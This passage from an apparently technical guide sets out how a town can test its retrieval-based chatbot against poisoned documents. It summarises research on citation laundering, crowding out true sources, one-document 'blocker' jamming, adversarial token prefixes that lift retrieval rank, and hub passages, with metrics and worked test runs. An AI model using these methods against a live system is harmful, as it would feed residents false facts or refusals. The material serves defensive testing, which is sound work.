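The failure rates in these studies range from 3% to 94%, largely because the studies count different things, so a tester can't use any of them as a baseline. The tester needs to run the chatbot without the planted document first, using the same questions as the attack. The result of the attack is the increase in the failure rate over that run.

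### CiteShade: one planted document and three conditions

Guo designed CiteShade, published in September 2026, to produce citation laundering with a single planted document. The attacker can write that document but can't change the question, the model, the prompt, the search program, any other document or the order of the documents. At least one of the other documents still supports the correct answer. For each question, the attacker chooses a false answer and a trusted source that the chatbot should cite for it. The source is relevant to the question but contains no evidence for the false answer.

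The attack succeeds only if three conditions hold:

- The search retrieves the planted document.
- The model gives the false answer, although the correct evidence is also in the prompt.
- The model attaches the label of the trusted source to the false answer.

Retrieval and the false answer were already the conditions for PoisonedRAG, the earlier attack. The condition on the citation is new.

To make the target model give the false answer, Guo had a language model write a short, encyclopedia-style page that stated the answer as fact. A program put the page in the prompt, asked the target model the question, and tried another page if the false answer didn't appear. This took about three attempts per question. To make the model cite the trusted source, Guo added a sentence that mentioned the source's label beside the false answer. The sentence contains no instruction. It works because a model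 that repeats a claim tends to repeat the label next to it.

Guo used 100 questions from MultiModalQA, which combines text with tables, and 100 from HotpotQA, which uses only text. Both collections are public, and most of the questions require facts from two sources. Each prompt contained three documents. Two had evidence for the correct answer, and Guo replaced the third with the planted document. Six small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered the questions.

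The results use three measures:

attack success rate = answers that contain the false answer / all answers

target citation rate = answers that cite the chosen trusted source / all answers

citation laundering rate = answers that do both / all answers

Most of the detailed results come from one reference model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. These are its results on MultiModalQA:

| Third document in the prompt | False answer | Cites the trusted source | Laundering |
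|---|---|---|---|
| Original document | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| Original document with its words scrambled | 1% | 29% | 0% |
| One sentence that states the false answer | 48% | 24% | 6% |
| Text that orders the model to answer and cite as told | 29% | 35% | 13% |
| Encyclopedia-style page | 55% | 13% | 1% |
| Full attack: page, added sentence and favourable position | 68% | 25% | 13% |

Getting the model to give a false answer was much easier than controlling which source it cited. The encyclopedia-style page alone changed more than half of the answers but produced laundering in only one. When laundering failed, the model usually gave either the correct answer or the false one with a different citation. Giving the model an order produced no more laundering than the full attack, which contains no orders.

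The prompt also affects the result. When Guo told the model to put a citation after every claim, laundering by direct order rose from 13% to 29%. Operators often include such a rule to make answers easier to check, so the tester should use the chatbot's actual prompt.

### Results across the six models

Guo reused the pages written for the reference model on the other five without adapting them. An attacker who tuned the pages to each model might achieve higher rates than these. The table gives the laundering rate under the full attack and the rate on the same measure with no attack.

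| Model | MultiModalQA, no attack | MultiModalQA, full attack | HotpotQA, no attack | HotpotQA, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0% | 13% | 3% | 23% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 30% | 12% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 9% | 13% | 19% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3% | 27% | 11% | 42% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1% | 64% | 7% | 49% |

Gemma-4-E4B had the highest laundering rate in the study, 84%, which is not shown in this table. It reached that rate on MultiModalQA when the planted text included instructions on which answer to give and which source to cite. Without such instructions, its highest rate was 64%. At the other extreme, Qwen2-VL-2B almost never wrote citations in the required format, so it produced almost no citations that could be laundered.

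The HotpotQA columns show why a clean run, with no planted document, is essential. Qwen3-8B appears to launder 19% of answers under attack, but the measure also counted 13% in the clean run. The attack added only six answers out of a hundred, and Guo warns against trusting differences of a few points at this sample size.

There was no laundering in the clean run, so the measure must also count other errors. For some questions the answer is yes or no, so the attacker's answer is simply the wrong one, which a model may give by mistake. The scoring program also looks only for the words of the false answer, so it can count a sentence that denies the false answer as a success. Guo read 22 of the outputs counted as laundering and found that all of them asserted the false answer. Testers should read a sample too, preferably with someone who doesn't know which run each answer came from.

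Guo concludes that a model's vulnerability depends on how readily it cites. The results table only partly supports this. A model that never cites can't launder, but among the others, those that cite more don't always launder more. On MultiModalQA with no attack, Qwen3-8B cited the trusted source in 60% of answers and Gemma-4-E4B in 36%. Under the full attack, Qwen3-8B laundered 9% and Gemma-4-E4B 64%. Gemma-4-E4B also obeyed planted orders most readily, which may better explain its result. An operator therefore can't rely on choosing a model that cites less to avoid laundering.

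### Deleting documents to find the cause

If an answer gives a false fee and cites the council, the tester needs to know whether the planted page caused the error. The model might instead have misread a genuine passage or drawn on its training data. The tester can check by removing one document at a time and asking the question again.

When the model's probabilities are available, the influence of document i on an answer y is

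influence of i on y = ln p(y | question, all documents) − ln p(y | question, all documents except i)

Suppose the probability of "90 euros" is 0.50 with all the documents and 0.01 without the planted page. The page's influence is ln(0.50 / 0.01), or about 3.9. If the probability stays at 0.50 when the tester removes the cited council page, that page's influence is zero. (The paper's printed formula has the opposite sign, but its verbal description matches this version.)

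Guo ran this test on 20 successful attacks for each of several simpler forms of planted text. In every case the planted document had more influence on the false answer than any other document. Its average influence ranged from 3.9 to 4.8 across the forms. Removing it made the false answer roughly 50 to 120 times less likely, while removing the other documents made almost no difference.

Guo's stricter definition of laundering uses a broader measure, which compares the probabilities of all possible answers with and without a document:

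overall influence of i = Σ p(y) × ln( p(y) / p₋ᵢ(y) ), summed over the possible answers y

Here p₋ᵢ is the probability after document i is removed, and the calculation ignores the citation labels. Under this definition, an answer counts as laundering only if the planted document has the greatest overall influence. The full attack on the reference model produced 13 nominal cases of laundering. The planted document had the greatest influence in five of them, so the strict laundering rate is 5%. The cited source had the greatest influence in seven.

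This conflicts with the abstract's claim that the planted document drove the answer in every measured case. For the single false sentence, the planted document came first in 20 of 20 cases in one part of the paper but in 2 of 6 in another, probably because the paper uses the narrow measure in one place and the broad measure in the other.

The narrow measure is more useful to a tester because a trusted page can shape an answer's general content without being the source of its false detail. The reference model gave the attacker's answer to 1 question in 100 when the third document was the original or a scrambled copy, and to 68 with the full attack. Probably at most one or two of the 13 laundered answers would have been false without the attack. The 13% figure is closer to the share of readers who would have seen a false claim credited to a source that didn't contain it, though 5% is a fair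 count under Guo's definition.

### How the order of the sources changes the result

With no attack, the reference model cited the second source in 25% of answers, the third in 20% and the first in 6%. Guo made use of this by putting the trusted source second and the planted document third. When the trusted source was first instead, laundering by direct order fell from 13% to 3%, and laundering by a single false sentence fell from 6% to 2%. Guo says that the second position multiplied laundering by three or four for every form of text, but the paper's figures range from less than double for one form to nine times for another, with very few cases in each.

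The favourable arrangement is hard to reconcile with an attacker who can't reorder documents. Guo replies that an attacker can influence the order indirectly, for example through a page's title or date, or by choosing which source to target. But in a separate retrieval test on about 500 documents, the search ranked the encyclopedia-style page first for 44% of questions, whereas the main experiment always puts it third. The added sentence also depends on document order, because it names the trusted source by a label such as S2, which many chatbots give only to the source that comes second. An attacker who can question the chatbot may be able to learn the usual order from its answers, but one who can only publish a page has to guess. The 13% is therefore best read as the result for a lucky or well-informed attacker.

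The retrieval test supports another part of the threat model. The search ranked the encyclopedia-style page among the top five results for 97% of questions, compared with 26% for a single false sentence. In an index with many thousands of documents, the page would have to outrank more documents.

The position effect may not carry over to other models. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) found that models relied most on the first documents when the prompt presented them in ranked order, but that influence spread evenly when the researchers shuffled the documents. This is almost the reverse of Guo's result, in which the first position did worst, although the study measured influence on the answer, not citations. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models which reason at length before answering show little position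 bias on questions about several documents. It tested two DeepSeek models and also measured answers, not citations. A tester should expect position to matter, but can't assume that the second position is the most dangerous.

### Evidence from commercial products

Guo tested six models, none of them a leading commercial model and all far smaller than the ones behind the major chatbots. Studies of commercial products instead measure how often a chatbot faithfully cites a planted or partisan source, which is easier to achieve than laundering.

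*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a test in which researchers invented ten harmless subjects and published one post about each on YouTube and on two Chinese sites, Sohu and CSDN. They then asked ten AI search platforms three questions about each subject every day for a week, which gave 210 answers per subject. The platforms cited the posts about an invented smart-home device in 22% of answers and included details planted in them in 17%. For an invented television show, the figures were 30% and 24%. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited posts on the most subjects, and DeepSeek cited none of the posts.

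These subjects were data voids, so the results are little evidence about a question like the parking fee. NPR found the same pattern when its reporters asked ChatGPT about five Michigan city council candidates, a subject few people write about. ChatGPT cited a site from the partisan network every time.

Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports on a broader audit by NewsGuard, a company that sells reliability ratings for news sites. Seven chatbots cited partisan sites that resembled local news in 48.2% of 168 answers, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, but NPR's independent test supports its finding for ChatGPT.

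An operator who uses a leading commercial model thus has good reason to test for planted sources that the model cites faithfully. How often such a model would launder a citation is an open question that can't be settled from the 0% or the 84% for Guo's small models, so the operator has to run the test.

### A procedure for testing one question

The test consists of five runs on a private copy of the index, ideally repeated for every question in the test set. The town's parking question, with invented results, shows how the runs relate to each other.

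The planted page, P, is the 90-euro page from the earlier example, published here by a neighbourhood association. It ranks fourth, so the prompt contains A, B, C, P and D. A and C give the correct fee. The council's parking guide (B) doesn't mention the fee, so it is the page to check for laundering.

1. Clean run. The tester asks the question with the original five passages and records the answers and their citations. Any false fee or unsupported citation here belongs to the baseline.
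2. Scrambled-document control. The tester shuffles the words of P and inserts the result in fourth place by hand, since the search might not retrieve it. If this also produces false answers, strange text is confusing the model, and the content of the planted page isn't to blame.
3. Planted documents. One version of P simply states the false fee. Another also names the council's parking guide as its source. A version that gives the model an order gets a separate score.
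4. Rotated order. The tester moves the first passage to the end, asks again, and repeats this until every passage has been in every position. This separates the effect of the text from the effect of its place.
5. Deletion test. Where laundering has occurred, the tester removes each passage in turn and counts how often the false fee still appears.

The tester asks the question 20 times in each run. In the rotated run, that means four times in each of the five orders.

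| Run | Answers that say 90 euros | Of these, citing P | Of these, citing a council page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambled P | 0 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| P states the false fee | 8 of 20 | 7 | 1 |
| P also names the parking guide | 11 of 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Same page, rotated order | 10 of 20 | 6 | 4 |

Answers that cite P are faithful citations of a planted source. Those that cite a council page are candidates for laundering, once the tester has confirmed that the page doesn't give the 90-euro fee. Naming the parking guide raised the number of these candidates from one to six, though one question isn't enough to establish the size of the effect. The number fell to four in the rotated run, which could be chance, but those four show that the problem doesn't depend entirely on the usual order. The result in the usual order is the best estimate of what residents would see for this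 question.

For the deletion test, the tester uses the version of P that names the parking guide. Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed for the formulas above. As a rough substitute, the tester can collect repeated answers with all the passages and with one removed, then subtract the share of false answers without that passage from the share with all of them.

| Passage removed | Answers that say 90 euros | Influence on the false fee |
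|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 20 | – |
| A: council fees page | 15 of 20 | −0.20 |
| B: council parking guide | 11 of 20 | 0 |
| C: council minutes | 13 of 20 | −0.10 |
| P: planted page | 0 of 20 | 0.55 |
| D: association page on how to apply | 10 of 20 | 0.05 |

The false fee disappears only when P is removed. Removing B, the parking guide, changes nothing, so the answers that cite it for the false fee took that fee from P. The negative numbers for A and C are expected, because those pages contain the correct fee and removing them makes the false one more likely to appear. The 0.05 for D reflects a single answer and is probably noise.

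When the tester deletes a passage, the system must not replace it with the next one in the ranking, since the tester would then be measuring the effect of two changes. The remaining passages should keep their labels. Saved answers have to be off, or the chatbot may repeat an answer from before the deletion. If two planted pages give the same false fee, removing either one may have no effect while the other remains, so the tester also needs to remove them together.

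These runs put the planted page directly into the prompt, or assume that the search will find it. A final check runs the whole system, including the search. If the search retrieves P for only half of the ways residents ask about the fee, the chatbot will give the false answer less often than the table suggests. The tester should report the retrieval rate and the laundering rate separately, because they need different fixes.

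Testing for undue trust requires one more comparison. The tester keeps the text and position of P but changes its heading from the association's name to "Official council information". If the false fee then appears in 15 of 20 answers instead of 8, the heading is the likely reason. The tester should repeat the comparison on other questions and check whether the website shows residents P's heading or the name of the association that published it.

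## Testing whether planted documents can crowd out or silence relevant sources

A test for misleading citations leaves the correct passages in the prompt. Crowding tests measure whether planted documents can push those passages out, and jamming tests measure whether the documents can stop the model from using them.

### Four ways to lose a relevant source

Crowding usually takes several planted documents for each question, while jamming takes only one. The jamming document fills a place in the top k, so it may push out the lowest-ranked relevant passage, but the other relevant passages stay in the prompt.

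When embeddings have hundreds of numbers, some passages end up close to a great many questions, including questions on unrelated subjects. This property is called hubness, and the passages are called hubs. Each hub takes up a place in many prompts. Some hubs arise naturally, and an attacker can also build one.

Relevant passages can also drop out with no attacker involved. If the town publishes a list of fees every January and never deletes the old ones, five outdated lists that are almost identical to the current one may outrank it. An association that publishes far more than anyone else can similarly crowd out other sources.

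| Cause | Planted documents | Relevant passages in the prompt | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding | Several for each question | Few or none | A false answer, or one without evidence |
| Jamming | One for each question | Nearly all | A refusal |
| Planted hub | One for many questions | Nearly all | Depends on the hub's text |
| Duplicates or a prolific source | None | Some or none | An outdated or one-sided answer |

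### What to measure

Before planting anything, the tester marks which passages in the index are relevant to each test question. Three measures then show what changes:

recall at k = relevant passages in the top k / all relevant passages in the index

source share = places in the top k held by one source / k

answer retention = questions answered both before and after planting / questions answered before planting

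Recall shows whether the search still finds the evidence, and source share shows which sources now fill the search results. Answer retention covers only questions that the index can answer and the chatbot did answer in the clean run, because planted documents can't jam a question that the chatbot already declines. The jamming rate is 1 minus answer retention.

A wrong answer still counts as an answer, so the tester also needs to count the correct ones.

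### A relevant passage in sixth place

A resident asks the town's chatbot whether beehives are allowed on allotments. Only one passage in the index answers the question, in the minutes of a meeting at which the council allowed two hives per plot. It ranks third, behind two general pages about allotments. Someone then plants three pages that say the council has banned hives. The scores in this example are invented.

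| Rank | Before planting | Score | After planting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How to rent an allotment | 0.80 | Planted page | 0.88 |
| 2 | Rules on sheds and water | 0.78 | Planted page | 0.86 |
| 3 | Minutes: two hives per plot | 0.75 | Planted page | 0.85 |
| 4 | Allotment waiting list | 0.66 | How to rent an allotment | 0.80 |
| 5 | Community garden open day | 0.61 | Rules on sheds and water | 0.78 |
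| 6 | Weedkiller on council land | 0.57 | Minutes: two hives per plot | 0.75 |

With k = 5, recall falls from 1 to 0, and the planted pages hold three of the five places, a share of 0.6. In general, an attacker needs k − r + 1 planted passages that score above a passage at rank r to push it out of the top k. Here r = 3, so the attacker needs 5 − 3 + 1 = 3.

If the town raises k to 10, the minutes return to the prompt and recall is 1 again. The planted share falls to 0.3, and the attacker needs eight pages instead of three. But the prompt still contains three passages that ban hives and only one that allows them, so the model may still give the wrong answer.

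The larger k also makes the prompt longer. If each passage has 150 tokens and the instruction and question together have 250, the prompt grows by 75%, from 1,000 tokens to 1,750. The town pays for the extra tokens on every question, including those that nobody attacks. Four of the five extra passages don't help answer this question. A larger k also lets in weaker planted pages, since a page now has to beat only the tenth-ranked passage to reach the model.

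It helps to record the rank of each relevant passage well beyond k, perhaps down to 50th place. A passage ranked sixth and one ranked fortieth both give a recall of 0 at k = 5, but raising k to 10 would retrieve only the one ranked sixth.

### Five planted texts for five places

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five texts for each question in collections of 2.7 million to 8.8 million texts. Each planted text was the question followed by about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supported a false answer. The attacker had no access to the search program or the answering model. The researchers tested eight models, including PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, on 100 questions from each of three public collections. The models gave the attacker's answer to between 88% and 99% of the questions.

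These figures reflect how fully the planted texts crowded out other sources as much as how persuasive they were. The search retrieved five texts per question, and on average 89% to 100% of them were planted, depending on the collection, so the model received almost no other text. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five texts per question, the additional ones were genuine and the attack succeeded less often.

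In one comparison attack, Zou and colleagues planted texts that contained only the question, with no false answer. On the Natural Questions collection, these texts took all five places, but the attacker's answer appeared for just 3% of questions. Zou and colleagues counted the attack as a failure because they were measuring false answers. It might still satisfy an attacker who only wants to suppress the truth, since the prompt no longer contained any evidence. Testers should therefore record how many correct answers disappear, as well as how many planted answers appear.

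*Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) reported much lower success rates. Its standard system used Llama 3 8B and retrieved six passages. The researchers planted one document for each of 119 questions, then reworded the questions so that the attacker did not know the exact wording. Most attacks produced the false answer about 40% of the time. Counting replies that gave both the false answer and the correct one raised the rate to as much as 60%.

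The number of planted passages probably explains much of the gap. A planted document in *Rag 'n Roll* supplied on average about two of the six passages, compared with nearly all five in *PoisonedRAG*. Adding documents also made up for not optimising them. Two plain false articles did about as well as one that the researchers had optimised to rank highly. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time with six planted documents and one genuine one, and about 45% of the time with four genuine documents.

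Crowding can also make a chatbot look more helpful to an operator who tracks only unanswered questions. Before the attack, the system in *Rag 'n Roll* gave neither the correct answer nor the attacker's for 25% of questions, often because it declined to answer. After the researchers planted articles with the question inserted just before the false answer, that figure fell to 3%.

### Later attacks and a newer model

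An attacker may not need to remove the correct passage if the planted text can discredit it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a single planted text stating that the correct answer is outdated and that newer data support the false one. The genuine passages then look like examples of the outdated information. The basic version worked only for the question it targeted. A different question about the same fact still got a correct answer, so the researchers had a language model write a more general version.

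*Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) repeated the *PoisonedRAG* attack with GPT-4o as the answering model. On Natural Questions, the share of correct answers fell from 82% to between 50% and 74%, depending on which small model wrote the planted texts. This effect is much smaller than the original success rates suggest, but GPT-4o may not be the reason. The small models wrote weaker texts than GPT-4 had, and only 39% to 82% of those texts were closer to the question than the genuine passages. The measures also differed, since *PoisonedRAG* counted how often the model gave the attacker's answer, while the later paper measured the loss of correct answers.

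Their own attack, which did more damage, changes individual words in a genuine passage, such as names and dates, and keeps the versions that stay close to the question while making the correct answer less likely. On a collection of questions about lesser-known subjects, correct answers fell from 92% to 7% in the worst case. GPT-4o got 70% right with no retrieved passages, so the poisoned index was far worse than no index.

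### Crowding without an attacker

Many indexing programs cut documents into overlapping passages so that a sentence at the boundary is not lost. In the standard set-up of *Rag 'n Roll*, each 1,000-character passage shared 200 characters with the next. A single false article, with nothing added to raise its rank, took an average of 1.9 of the six places. A genuine article on the same subject could easily take as many.

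The tester can measure this before planting anything by calculating the source share in the clean index. It works best to group pages by publisher, because one association may own several web addresses, and to count near-identical pages as one source. If the town's old fee lists fill four of the five places for a question about this year's fee, the chatbot has a crowding problem worth fixing even if no one attacks it.

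Repetition isn't always harmful. In *Rag 'n Roll*, additional genuine documents reduced the attack's success, but these were separate web pages that each answered the question. Five copies of one fee list don't provide that independent support. The copies may keep a false page out of the prompt while the list is correct, but they may also keep out the correction once the fee changes.

### Getting one text into the top five

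A planted text has no effect unless the search retrieves it. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied this step on 11 public collections, using 100 questions from each and one planted text per question. The text was an instruction to answer "Yes" to everything. By itself, it never reached the top five search results because it was unrelated to the questions.

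The researchers then put a few tokens in front of the order. They chose these tokens with an automatic search that sent many candidates to the embedding model and kept those that brought the text closest to the question. With five to ten tokens, the text reached the top five results almost every time on seven of the collections. On the harder collections, about 15 tokens typically got it there more than 80% of the time.

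The plain articles in *Rag 'n Roll* needed no such help, because an article about allotments is already close to a question about allotments. So a tester who finds that the search doesn't retrieve unrelated planted instructions has learned little about whether it would retrieve false pages on the subject of the question.

The attack's success depended on how well the genuine passages matched the question, and the size of the collection made no visible difference. Chang and colleagues measure this match by the score of the fifth-ranked genuine passage. On MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web texts, the score averaged 0.75 for questions where the attack succeeded and 0.82 where it failed. On a small medical collection it averaged about 0.64, and the attack never failed. The tester can read the same score from the town's logs. It is 0.71 for the parking permit question and 0.61 for the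 beehive question, so the beehive question is the easier target. But scores from different embedding models are not comparable, so the tester should use these scores only to rank questions within one index.

Newer embedding models were no safer. The attack worked almost every time on all eight the researchers tried, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. It was less reliable when the attacker built the text for a different model from the one the system used. Text built for a small open model reached the top five results only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, while text built for OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. Keeping the choice of embedding model secret may therefore help, but an operator can't rely on it.

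Chang and colleagues also planted a single false statement instead of an instruction. On Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B, it produced the attacker's answer for 58% of questions. In *PoisonedRAG*, five planted texts achieved 97% on the same collection and model. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also states how many documents the attacker planted.

### Jamming with one document

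Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov showed in *Machine Against the RAG* that one document can stop a chatbot from answering even when the prompt contains the answer. They released the paper as a preprint in 2024 and presented it at USENIX Security in 2025.

The attacker can add one document, edit it repeatedly and ask the chatbot questions. The attacker can't see or change other documents and doesn't know which models the chatbot uses, but does know the exact question to block. A business owner might use such a document to keep bad reviews out of an AI summary.

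The planted document, which the researchers call a blocker, has two parts. The first is the question itself, so that the search retrieves the document. The second makes the model decline. The researchers tried three ways to produce the second part:

- an order to ignore the other passages and decline;
- a passage by GPT-4 Turbo suggesting that the answer is unknown or can't be given;
- a string of 50 tokens found by trial and error.

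The trial-and-error search starts with 50 exclamation marks. At each step, a program picks one position at random and tries 32 other tokens there. It puts each version of the document in the index in turn, asks the chatbot the question, and keeps the version whose answer is closest to a chosen refusal. The refusal may be that there isn't enough information, that an answer could be harmful, or that the model can't give false information. The search stops when the chatbot answers "I don't know" or when progress stalls. It can take thousands of questions. The finished string looks like gibberish and contains no instructions.

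The researchers took 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS MARCO and set k to 5. They left out the questions that a chatbot had not answered before the attack. The search retrieved the blocker for more than 97% of the targeted questions and for no others. The table shows how many questions the trial-and-error strings jammed. Each range covers both collections, two embedding models and the three kinds of refusal.

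| Model | Questions jammed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58–72% |
| Llama 2 13B | 51–60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44–73% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41–54% |
| Vicuna 13B | 31–50% |
| Mistral 7B | 28–45% |

Planted orders were less consistent, jamming up to 90% of questions in some settings and fewer than 10% in others. The passages written by GPT-4 Turbo never jammed more than 53% of questions.

A blocker in the top five pushes out the passage that was fifth, so losing that passage might have caused the refusals. To check, Shafran and colleagues retrieved only four passages and planted nothing. On the three models they tested, this left at most 10% of questions unanswered. A blocker with random tokens in its second part jammed at most 15%. Most of the effect therefore came from the words that the attack's search had found for that part.

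Planting more blocker documents weakened the attack, whereas crowding works better with more planted documents. On Llama 2 7B, one blocker jammed 66% of questions and three jammed 46%, perhaps because the researchers had built each blocker separately and their effects conflicted. Retrieving 10 passages instead of 3 also reduced jamming, from 72% to 26% of questions on Vicuna 7B but only from 60% to 51% on Llama 2 7B.

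### Jamming on larger models

Blockers transferred poorly between models. A string built for one small model jammed at most 19% of questions on another. On eight larger models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest rate was 13%. The attacker controls only one of the five passages, which makes it hard to write a text that works on every model.

An attacker who can question the target chatbot can run the search on it directly, without relying on transfer. Shafran and colleagues tried this with ten questions on three commercial models and jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o. The attack was therefore possible on commercial models of 2024, but ten questions are too few to estimate how often it works or to tell which model is most resistant.

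All these models are now old, so neither the 73% nor the 10% is a reliable estimate for a chatbot that runs on a current model. The study's controls and scoring method are more useful today than its rates because a tester can apply them to any model.

### Why refusals are hard to notice and to count

A resident can check a wrong fee against the council's own page, but a refusal gives them no claim to check. Even before any attack, the chatbots in the jamming study failed to answer between 7% and 51% of the questions, depending on the model and collection. A resident told that the chatbot found no information about beehives will probably assume the council has never published any.

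Refusals also vary so much in wording that a program can't easily count them. Shafran and colleagues used embeddings to compare each answer's similarity to a standard refusal with its similarity to the original answer, and found no clear dividing line between jammed and unjammed answers.

For example, they asked how many seasons of the television series *Goliath* were on Amazon. The jammed chatbot replied at length that the passages described the show's production and release but not the number of seasons. This reply had a similarity of 0.34 to the standard refusal and 0.78 to the original answer. The reply and the original answer were both about *Goliath*, and the embeddings reflected the subject more than whether the text answered the question.

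The trial-and-error search could still use similarity as a guide, because it only had to find a slightly better version at each step. To count successes, the researchers instead asked GPT-4 Turbo whether each reply answered the question, and they also searched the replies for the words "I don't know". The model's judgments matched a human reader's in more than 90% of over a hundred cases. In one of its mistakes, it counted a wrong answer as a refusal when a reply named Johann Sebastian Bach as the greatest English composer of the baroque period. The tester should therefore read a sample of the replies.

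### Safety ratings and jamming

Models with better safety ratings were sometimes easier to jam. DecodingTrust, a public benchmark of model safety, rated Llama 2 7B the most trustworthy of the three models Shafran and colleagues could compare, but they also jammed it most often. They think this is because such benchmarks reward models for refusing risky requests, and a blocker document exploits the same readiness to refuse.

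The explanation is plausible, but three models are not much evidence, and the benchmark had rated a different version of Mistral from the one in the study. Safety-related refusals also can't be the whole cause. On Llama 2 7B, blockers designed to trigger a refusal on safety grounds jammed 63–72% of questions, while those designed to trigger a claim of insufficient information jammed 58–65%. A general tendency to decline seems to matter more. A good safety score doesn't show that a model resists jamming, so the operator has to test for it separately.

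### One passage for many questions

Each blocker in the jamming study worked for one question, but a hub could affect far more. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) measures how often each item reaches the top k across a varied set of questions. This hub rate is the same as recurrence, but measured across all subjects instead of one topic. The paper gives an expected rate of 2–5% for normal documents and 20–50% or more for hubs. These figures can't suit every index, because each question fills k places shared among n passages, which makes the average hub rate k/n. With k = 5, the average is 5% in an index of 100 passages but 0.25% in an index of 2,000. In the larger index, a passage with a hub rate of 20% appears 80 times as often as the average.

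Habler and colleagues cite an experiment in which one planted item, built using only 100 random queries, ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 queries. However, that system searched for images that matched a caption. An attacker can change an image by amounts too small to see, but can change text only by whole characters or words. The result shows how strong hubness can be, but it doesn't predict what would happen in a text chatbot.

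A hub takes only one place in each prompt, so by itself it displaces only the lowest-ranked passage. The four-passage control in the jamming study suggests that this loss is usually small. The hub's text is the greater danger, because any instruction in it would reach the model with many different questions. Shafran and colleagues left open whether one blocker can jam a whole class of questions.

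The tester should also calculate the hub rate for each subject, because an attacker can build a hub for just one subject. Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions, 40 of them about parking, and one passage appears for 30 of those 40 and for no others. Its overall rate is 3%, but its rate for parking is 75%. The council's own fees page might show the same pattern, so the tester should read a passage with a high rate before concluding that it is an attack.

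### Hiding a page by adding to it

An attacker can also push a relevant page out of the results without planting a competing one. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) added ten tokens to the end of relevant documents, as someone could by commenting below an article. Their attacker doesn't know the residents' questions, the embedding model or the other documents. A language model first generates questions that the document might answer. A program then uses a freely available model to find tokens that move the document away from those questions.

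The researchers tested seven embedding models on questions about economics, psychology, biology and robotics. On six of them, the share of relevant documents in the top 25 fell by roughly 2 to 10 percentage points. For one model based on Qwen1.5, the average share fell from 36% to 29%. For the seventh model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, the share hardly changed. Re-ranking the results with a second model did not solve the problem, because a re-ranker can only reorder documents the first search found.

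These losses are modest, and the benchmark is so difficult that the search missed most relevant documents even before the attack. The researchers also measured the top 25 and top 50 results, not the top five that a chatbot like the town's would use. But the attacker needed very little access, and *Someone Hid It!* raises the possibility that innocent edits have similar effects. When the researchers had a language model write ordinary prose intended to make the documents less relevant, the documents usually ranked higher instead, probably because the new text stayed on the subject.

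In this case, no planted document appears in the top k, so the source share can look normal, and the tester can detect the problem only by measuring recall. The tester can add typical comments to the relevant pages in a private copy of the index and check how far each page's rank changes. The town should do this for every page whose comments are indexed together with its main text.

### Running the tests on the town's chatbot

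The town's tester chooses 40 questions whose answers are in the index and that the chatbot answered in the clean run. The tester repeats the clean run because answers vary even when nothing has changed. The tester then runs the questions with only four passages to measure the effect of losing the fifth.

For the crowding test, the tester plants five pages per question that state the same false fact in different words. Runs with one and three pages show how quickly the damage grows with the number of pages. The jamming test can start with a simple blocker, such as an association page saying that the council is reviewing the rule and that earlier information may no longer apply. The tester separately scores blockers that contain instructions to the chatbot. The trial-and-error search is worth running only if the threat model includes an attacker who can send the chatbot enough questions.

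The results below are invented, with k = 5 unless the table gives another value.

| Run | Recall | Places held by planted pages | Questions answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 0% | 40 of 40 | 38 |
| Clean, repeated | 90% | 0% | 39 of 40 | 37 |
| Four passages, nothing planted | 84% | 0% | 38 of 40 | 36 |
| Five false pages per question | 25% | 88% | 40 of 40 | 7 |
| One blocker per question | 84% | 20% | 22 of 40 | 21 |
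| One blocker per question, k = 10 | 95% | 10% | 28 of 40 | 27 |

Under crowding, recall falls sharply and most answers become wrong, but the chatbot still answers every question. Under jamming, recall is the same as in the run with four passages, but the chatbot answers 16 fewer questions, so the blocker's text caused those refusals, not the lost passage. Raising k to 10 recovers six of the lost answers, and the town has to decide whether that justifies the longer prompts.

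The tester should also repeat each attack with several wordings of the question, preferably taken from the chatbot's logs. A planted page that contains the exact test question has an unrealistic advantage, because residents may ask about "bees", "beehives" or "keeping a hive". If the search retrieves the page for only one of these wordings, the tester should report the result for each, so the town can see how much the attack depends on guessing the resident's wording.

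## Testing whether rate limits hold

Rate limits should stop a flood of questions from shutting down a chatbot or running up its operator's bill. They also keep one user from taking up all the capacity, and they limit how many attempts an attacker gets to improve a planted document.

One limit can rarely share out a service, protect its budget and protect its capacity. The town lets each internet address send 20 questions an hour, which shares the service reasonably well but hardly protects the budget. An attacker with 500 addresses can send 10,000 questions an hour without breaking the limit. If each question costs the town 1 cent (an invented figure), that comes to 100 euros an hour, and a monthly budget of 300 euros lasts three hours. The town also needs a cap on total spending to protect its budget, and a cap on how many questions the whole service handles at once to protect its capacity.

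### How limits count

A fixed-window limit counts requests in set periods, such as each clock minute, and resets the count when the next period starts. If the limit is L requests per minute, a user can send L requests in the last seconds of one minute and L more in the first seconds of the next, so the service admits 2L requests within seconds. The burst doesn't change the user's total for the day, so it threatens the service's capacity more than its budget.

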